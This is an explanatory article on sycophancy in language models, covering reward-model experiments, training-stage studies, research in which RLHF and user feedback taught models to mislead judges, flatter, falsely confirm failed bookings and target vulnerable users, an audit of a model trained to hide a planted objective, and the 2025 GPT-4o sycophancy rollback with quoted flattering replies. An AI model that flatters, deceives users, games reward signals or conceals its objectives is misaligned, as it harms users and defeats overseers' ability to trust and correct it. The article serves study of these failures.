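If the reward model favours flattery, optimising harder against it should produce more flattery. To test this, Sharma and colleagues first generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. The selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. The researchers then measured sycophancy at successive points in Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and found that biased feedback and repeated misattributions both increased. In a second model, with 52 billion parameters and a different reward model, biased feedback and the adoption of wrong suggestions increased, while repeated misattributions showed no clear trend.

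Only biased feedback increased in both training runs. The results for other forms of sycophancy depended on the prompts and optimisation method as well as the reward model. This fits Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's later finding that whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy depends on which responses the reward model scores higher for each prompt.

Sharma and colleagues also had the same reward model score answers after an added exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant promised to give it. Selecting answers by these scores consistently produced less sycophancy, so the reward model could tell the answers apart better than its ordinary scores implied. For the hardest misconceptions, they compared Claude 2's reward model with an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if one was available. Both chose among 4,096 answers from a model told to mislead.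 The ideal judge ended up with a flattering answer about 25% of the time and the reward model about 75% of the time, so the reward model passed over an available truthful answer for about half of these misconceptions.

The study concluded that human preferences were likely one cause of sycophancy among several. Anthropic's October 2023 website summary, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, tied the behaviour more closely to RLHF, calling it "a general behavior of RLHF models". A later version of the paper says "AI assistants" instead. This narrower wording is more accurate, because all five assistants had gone through pretraining and other tuning as well as RLHF, and the study included no model without human feedback for comparison. The study also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

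### Which stage of training is responsible

Early evidence conflicted on whether base models are sycophantic. Anthropic's 2022 evaluations and Wei and colleagues' tests both found that large base models repeated the user's opinion. Yao and colleagues recount that in 2023 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist ran one of Anthropic's opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only some of the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Repeating the test with Anthropic's wording and scoring rule changed the figures only slightly.

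Researchers could not settle this with commercial models because their developers rarely release intermediate versions. Some smaller developers now publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three such model families to measure sycophancy after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training, and at release. They tested whether a model gave up a correct answer when challenged, repeated a user's stated opinion, or flattered and validated users who asked for advice. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

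| Test | Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Repeats an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
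| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Instruction tuning raised social sycophancy much more, by 27 to 35 points. Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In two of the three model families, instruction data and preference data produced it about equally on average, but there was far more instruction data. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the data caused the behaviour, but suggest that developers who choose the training examples may bear more responsibility than users who prefer flattery.

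The results are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because these models are small and their preference training adjusts the model directly on pairs of answers instead of optimising against a reward model, which is where Sharma and colleagues saw increases. OLMo 3's tendency to repeat opinions also rose by nearly 12 points after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. That rise needs explaining, since flattery shouldn't be rewarded at that stage.

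The first test in the table also conflicts with work by Yao and colleagues, who studied 13 versions of models from five families. They separately measured how strongly a claim influences a model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, which a rate of changed answers combines. They measured firmness by the model's lead, the log probability of its own answer minus the log probability of the suggested answer. A claim's push is how much it reduces this lead, and the model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

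Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the one the user suggests 25%, a lead of ln(50/25), or 0.69. If the user's claim reduces that lead by 1.0, the model switches to the suggested answer. After further training, the model gives the two answers 90% and 2%, a lead of 3.81, so a claim that reduces the lead by 2.5 doesn't change its answer. Judged by its answers, the trained model is less sycophantic, although the user's claim influenced it two and a half times as much.

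With this distinction, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim that appeared in the prompt alongside the question, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable speaker's. But base models largely kept their answers when the user merely objected to them. Every version with further training, even those with only instruction tuning, gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. If the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models abandoned firm answers almost as readily as weak ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

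Yao and colleagues' experiments included the same Llama base model that Yang and colleagues used for Tülu 3, but the two groups got opposite results for it. The difference in their rebuttals probably explains much of this. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues escalated to arguments and citations, the kind of claims that already influence base models. Other studies also disagree about whether base models back down when challenged, and Yao and colleagues point out that these studies use different methods to test the models in conversation.

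Deference to a claim seems to appear very early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which compares 741 saved versions of models from pretraining onwards, cites a study of OLMo 2 in which the effect of a suggested answer began within the first few billion tokens (short pieces of text) of pretraining. This probably reflects how people write, since a question that follows a professor's opinion often gets an answer in line with it. It can't be a learned pursuit of approval, because nobody has yet approved or disapproved of anything the model has written. The same writing pattern may explain part of the effect in Wei and colleagues' false sums, given the user's credentials in their example. Agreement with an opinion in the prompt is therefore poor evidence for Cotra's mechanism. Giving way to an objection that offers no reasons is somewhat better evidence, although instruction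 tuning alone can produce that behaviour.

RLHF can still strengthen sycophancy that a model already has, and automated judges can do the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded validation anyway, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each of 20 sets of rules chosen because they were likely to reward agreement. After 1,000 steps, these models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests on average, against 36.93% for models trained on rules that favoured the opposite qualities. The gap was small but had grown throughout training. Among 20 qualities picked at random, some led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites and others led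 to less.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose countering the amplification by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They derive the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement learning from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. By design, the penalty does not reduce the sycophancy the model already has, which made up most of the sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' three model families.

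## 2024 to early 2025: Does training on approval teach models to mislead?

A sycophantic answer usually repeats something the user already believes, while a misleading answer gives someone a false belief they didn't have before. Training on approval could produce both, because raters who hold an opinion tend to reward agreement with it, and raters who have no opinion and can't check an answer tend to reward whatever looks right. The people who approved of the claw in the 2017 experiment were in the second group. They had no prior opinion about the claw, and the camera angle made it look as if it was grasping the object.

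Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into a scale of four levels, from lowest to highest: sycophancy, fabricated reasoning, exploiting the judge's blind spots, and tampering with tests, logs or sensors. The scale doesn't show that a model at one level will move to the next. In 2024, researchers began to test whether training on approval could lead a model beyond flattery.

### Judges with three minutes

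Sharma and colleagues had found that reward models and crowdworkers sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to the truth, but those falsehoods came from a model instructed to write them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to write such falsehoods without being told to.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a human judge with limited time approves of it, and what score it gets in training, which stands in for the judge's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) directly raises only the score. If the score shares the judges' weaknesses, a model that learns to exploit it may also fool the judges.

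One task was reading comprehension. The model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and it had to argue for its choice. The other was writing programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task twice, once with a reward model built from human verdicts on similar arguments and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Judges in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers instead rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.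 This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between judges.

The reading task had 35 final judges, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming task had 10, all students with Python experience. Reading judges had three minutes and could consult the passage, while programming judges had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Judges in both tasks were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The change in approval below is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages before and after RLHF.

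| Task and reward signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved in any of them. In the first, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. The judges were not making less effort, as the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

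The models also invented evidence before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and their arguments sometimes contradicted themselves. After training, the fabrications were more convincing and the arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed them. One program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

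To check that the flawed score was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained other models directly on correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and the judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The researchers feared that a more capable system trained on approval might look correct so reliably that people would lose control without noticing.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the new models. The researchers concluded that a detector may work on deliberately trained misbehaviour but not on unintended misbehaviour.

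### A flaw in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the claim that nobody intended the misbehaviour. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They traced the problem to the code, which cut each passage to at most 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage. Because the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could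 reward little besides convincing arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passages and had the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original, it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but withheld the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing passages.

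The rerun covered one of the three settings and had no human judges. The programming result is less in doubt. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has rerun that task without these limits. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. However, their paper doesn't mention the truncation and presents the training as standard practice.

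The reading experiment still supports the narrower claim that training on approval makes wrong answers more persuasive when neither the model nor its scorer can tell what is true. That may well happen on very hard problems, but the experiment doesn't show that it happens whenever developers use RLHF. It also doesn't show deception as this reference defines it, because a model that has seen a tenth of a story usually can't represent the right answer to a question about it. The model might, however, represent the fact that it made up a quotation.

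### Training on users' approval

Carroll, one of the three critics, thought the danger was real. A year earlier, he had helped lead an experiment on a different signal, user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues explained that companies might train on this feedback because it is free, tracks satisfaction and engagement, and helps developers fit a product to each person.

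User feedback also lets a model learn about the person who will score its answer, because users reveal things about themselves as they talk. A paid rater normally judges someone else's conversation, so the model knows nothing about the rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

Williams and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users in conversations about personal problems, decisions about risky conduct, political opinions and travel bookings, and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

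Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost every conversation, and the exceptions were about risky conduct. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to endorse even extreme political views and to encourage conduct that would harm the simulated user when that user rewarded encouragement. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The booking conversations come closest to deception. The model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the failure, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Unlike the reading model, which worked from shortened passages, this model had the error in the text it was given, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the false claim. But only examining the model's internals could establish that it still represented the failure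 when it claimed success.

### Targeting the few

Most people don't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to hurt themselves, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of simulated users who did. When only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from background details in the conversation and behaved harmfully with them, while treating almost everyone else appropriately.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that 98% of users approve of sound advice 90% of the time and harmful advice 5% of the time, while the other 2% approve of sound advice 20% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval in 88.6% of conversations, and giving everyone harmful advice earns it in 6.7%. Giving the majority sound advice and the minority harmful advice earns it in 90.0%. Because the minority is so small, a model that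 treats everyone the same gets more approval by giving sound advice, but a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most by giving harmful advice only to the minority.

This also makes the behaviour hard to find. In the example, a tester who samples 50 users at random has about a 36% chance of missing the minority entirely. Williams and colleagues ran their models on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable feedback often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of users gave exploitable feedback, any difference disappeared. The tests measure average behaviour on general prompts, but the harm depended on which user the model was talking to.

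The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in some booking conversations the model stopped claiming false success and instead discouraged the user from booking at all, which is harder to detect. The filter removed the false claims, but training still rewarded the model for avoiding bad news. Cotra had worried in 2021 that correction might teach a model to hide its misconduct better, and this is a small example of that effect in a model that needed no long-term plan to produce it.

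Williams and colleagues also let one model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, often while describing a willingness to manipulate or deceive. Its reasoning about the same user changed when the researchers altered only the character traits in the prompt. The researchers were cautious about this apparent evidence of intent because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer. They suggested that training had distorted the reasoning to fit whatever behavior earned approval, even though they hadn't trained the model with written reasoning.

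The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledged that their setup for decisions about risky conduct was unrealistic. They argued that this matters less because of the 2% result, since a few real people who reward harmful answers would be enough. That result does show that a developer can't rely on the sensible majority of users to protect the rest. But how quickly a company's model would learn this behavior depends on how often real users reward harmful answers, how well the model can identify those users, and what other training signals counteract their feedback. The experiment measured none of these outside simulation.

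Models often carried habits learned in one kind of conversation into others. This matters for the stronger claim that learning to exploit one score makes a model more likely to exploit others. In 2024, Anthropic researchers also reported that training on mild forms of gaming a score, such as flattery, sometimes carried over to more serious forms, though Williams and colleagues noted that this was very rare.

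### An objective planted to be found

Ngo and Cotra had feared that a model might come to pursue a high score for its own sake, a more general goal than pleasing a particular user, and use what it knows about its training to do so. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model they had deliberately given this kind of goal, to see whether investigators could discover it.

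They called the objective "reward-model sycophancy", which meant doing whatever reward models favour, whether or not the user would like it. In a hypothetical case, a model that believed reward models favour lists might turn a condolence letter into bullet points. An ordinary sycophantic model would avoid bullet points there because a grieving reader doesn't want them.

The biases in the study were fictional. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a later version of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B, points out that outside reviewers therefore can't detect the exploitation just by reading the model's answers. Anthropic also trained the model never to admit the objective when asked.

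Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its planted objective, and Marks and colleagues reported that three of them found it. The blinding made this a test of detection, since investigators who know the answer can find evidence for it almost anywhere. These teams had to notice that something was wrong and work out what connected the symptoms.

Marks and colleagues also described a way around the concealment. Training a model not to confess changes what it writes as the assistant, but the model can also write other parts of a conversation. If an investigator has it write the user's next message or continue a piece of plain text, the output may reveal information that its replies as the assistant leave out.

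The audit shows that skilled people can uncover a hidden objective when there is one to find, though with only four teams the success rate is a rough estimate. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an objective, because the researchers planted this one. The way they planted it may also have made it easier to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents that described it, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues' work, and others from example conversations. With its most successful tool, the agent found the behaviour in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against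 confession.

If an objective arose in ordinary training, it would come from rewarded behaviour and no documents would describe it, so it might be harder to find than the one in the March 2025 audit. But the agent was a small model, and its failures don't show that human teams would have failed.

The agent also found flattery easier to detect than deference. It reliably identified models that flattered users just by talking to them, because they flattered in ordinary conversation. Deference is harder to spot because an investigator may have to contradict a model several times before it shows. Without extra tools, the agent recognised models that deferred to users in only 17 of 64 attempts. With transcripts from an automated tool that holds longer conversations, it recognised them in 41.

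Models can learn to exploit a reward signal without researchers planting the behavior. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had learned during training to pile up caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty favored them. The company returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training. This is one confirmed case of a model exploiting a particular score, which is far from a general objective to please reward models.

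### Which reading had gained

By April 2025, the view of sycophancy as exploitation of a reward model, or more broadly of any reward signal, had gained the most support. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, harmful behaviour grew with training and followed the reward signal, which even determined which users the model treated badly. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when trained on correctness itself. The later critique of their reading task also fits this view, because accuracy improved once the model and its scorer could both see the passage. At the time, however, readers didn't know about the missing passages, so the study looked like stronger evidence that standard RLHF leads models to mislead people than it does now.

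The case for deception had strengthened less. Its best evidence was the model that falsely confirmed bookings even though the error message was in its input. In the March 2025 audit, researchers had trained the concealment into the model. None of these experiments showed scheming, and to give false confirmations the booking model needed only to learn that users rate good news above bad.

Flattery in commercial chatbots could still be a product flaw, caused by a particular choice of data or instructions that the developer could reverse. Williams and colleagues noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They couldn't show that the training was responsible, because they had no access to those systems and no versions trained without user feedback for comparison.

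## April–May 2025: The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on user approval. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Williams and colleagues had studied this kind of training with small models and simulated users. OpenAI used it on a leading model with real users, but published much less about the result than the researchers had. Outsiders know about it mainly from two company statements, dated 29 April and 2 May, and from what employees later told reporters.

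### From release to withdrawal

The dates come from the longer statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday the 25th. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began replacing the new model with an earlier one, a process that took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

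OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't planned much of an announcement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on release day that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Two days later he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates the second post to Sunday 27 April.

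The first explanation was the changed system prompt. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, compared leaked copies of the old and new versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old version told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had also written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later said that the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt since well before the update. The main fault was in the trained model.

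Reports disagree about which version users got back. OpenAI said only that it was an earlier one with more balanced responses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, identified it as a late-March version known internally as GG. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024 instead. The difference matters because, by the newspaper's account, GG was one of the updates Altman had complained about. If that is right, OpenAI replaced a very sycophantic model with one that was less so but still sycophantic.

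### What users saw

In the best-known example, a Reddit user presented a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift" (Willison, 2025). It also suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat (2025). When another user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Other replies were more worrying. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by four former US government technologists, includes this exchange. It also cites a user who said that after an hour's conversation the model began insisting that the user was a messenger from God.

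These examples show what the model could be led to write, but not how often it did so. Users picked the screenshots because they were striking, and some users were joking or testing the model. VentureBeat reported that one person who got a reply praising their clarity and self-trust had been pretending to have paranoid delusions. Goldman (2025) describes a more ordinary case in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, an article for Fortune. When she asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

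OpenAI's own description is the best evidence that the problem was general. The company wrote that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". These behaviors are mostly social sycophancy, along with excessive praise. Researchers had instead mainly measured whether a model gives in to users on claims that an experimenter can check.

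### How the training went wrong

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each combining many smaller changes to the training. During reinforcement learning, the company uses several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. These signals and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

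The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (information from a user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT), among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

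The company called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish weights, describe the primary signal, or report results from training the same model without the thumbs data, which would have directly tested that data's effect.

An invented example shows how a signal can lose control of the outcome without anyone removing it. Suppose there are only two signals, the primary one and user feedback, and that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w and user feedback has the rest, the total scores are:

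frank: 1.0w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.6w

flattering: 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.3w

The two are equal when 0.9w = 0.5, so the flattering answer scores higher once w falls below about 0.56. The table uses the earlier formula for the result of reinforcement learning, with a drift penalty b of 0.05 and a model that initially gives each answer half the time.

| Weight of the primary signal | Frank answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Flattering answers after training |
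|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 73% |

Now suppose that the primary signal's weight starts at 0.7 and that each of two proposed changes reduces it by 0.1. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, and most of the model's answers become flattering. This would match OpenAI's report that the changes looked good separately, although real changes to memory or training data wouldn't simply subtract from a weight. In this example, testing the changes one at a time could have given a warning if engineers had been measuring flattery, because it rises from 7% to 31% after the first change.

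The threshold also varies with the question, because it equals flattery's advantage on user feedback (0.5) divided by the sum of that advantage and frankness's advantage on the primary signal (0.4). If a user sees that an answer to a sum is wrong and gives it a thumbs-down, user feedback also favours the correct answer, and flattery loses at any weight. A model could therefore keep its scores in maths and coding while its advice about business plans got much worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's experiment with reward models showed the same dependence on the prompt.

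### How new was the user signal?

Willison (2025), commenting on the 2 May statement, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, since it had collected the data for years. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had described incorporating "user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback" in teaching its models. So the April update may have been the first to use thumbs data as a separate reward signal, but earlier models may already have been trained on user approval.

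*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a later Wall Street Journal article, supports this and describes a second kind of user signal. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. People involved in the training said OpenAI called the approach LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization". Versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals before its release improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning, but the model did very well with users, so engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates. Similarly, the training in Wen and colleagues' study raised judges' approval but barely changed correctness.

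If GPT-4o had already been learning from user preferences, the thumbs signal could have strengthened an existing tendency. That would also explain why Altman complained about more than one update. OpenAI's account suggests the tendency already existed, because it describes the primary signal as having held sycophancy in check. But the newspaper's account relies on unnamed people and doesn't give the share of training that used these comparisons, so it doesn't establish how much each signal contributed.

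### Checks that looked good

OpenAI's checks before releasing an update included offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. These covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

The company then ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users while others kept the old one. It compared the two on thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, reported that one candidate, later called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team.

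A good A/B result was weak evidence that the model had improved, because the test relied on the same kind of judgment as the new training signal. If users reward flattery during training, they will reward it in the test too. In the invented example, a test based only on user feedback would score the flattering model 0.9 and the frank one 0.4. The child in Cotra's story has the same problem after the long trial.

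It's less obvious why the public reaction differed so much from the test result. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that pleases someone once may annoy them by the tenth conversation. It's also possible that most users liked the new model and the complaints came from a vocal minority, as the newspaper's account suggests. Longer tests would fix the first problem, but if most people prefer flattery, they could simply confirm that preference. OpenAI published no A/B figures that would help decide between the two explanations.

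OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release. They mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches. It also checked models that might be at the frontier of capability for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of these tests was designed to find a model that harms well-meaning users by pleasing them.

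Georgetown Law's brief connects the failure to a wider decline in safety work at OpenAI. It lists the departure of many safety staff in 2024, a reported cut in testing time in early April 2025, and the removal of "mass manipulation" from the company's framework for severe risks ten days before the update. The timing is suggestive, but the link is weak because OpenAI's release process had never included a sycophancy test that could be cut. The company was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the process.

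OpenAI had no test for sycophancy even though its Model Spec told models to behave like a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that this astonished some experts, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. That evaluation might not have caught the problem with this model, however, because it tested whether models repeated users' opinions, not whether they praised users. Sharma and colleagues' tests had also often missed the harm in Williams and colleagues' models. OpenAI needed a test of praise and validation, and few existed in April 2025.

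### Warnings inside the company

The remaining check was a process OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the update had good scores and nobody could quantify the staff's impression. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

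OpenAI's statement and the newspaper's reporting differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, since some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. They also reported that, before the release, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem, according to three employees.

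The accounts can be reconciled if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a test finding. OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the newspaper's account is right, the testers had described the problem accurately, and it is harder to excuse the company's decision as a failure to interpret vague unease.

In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into them. Schechner and colleagues reported that some staff had warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe. The published account doesn't specify when staff gave this warning or whether they meant flattery in particular.

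Writers at Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 what OpenAI's internal messages would show about its knowledge of the risk, and who had approved the release. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on model sycophancy, among other subjects. The subpoena gives officials a legal way to seek answers to those questions.

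### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. In the 2 May statement it undertook to:

- formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and count hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good
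- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- in some cases, let volunteers try an early "alpha" version first
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

In its 29 April statement, OpenAI also said it was changing its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, including a choice of several default personalities.

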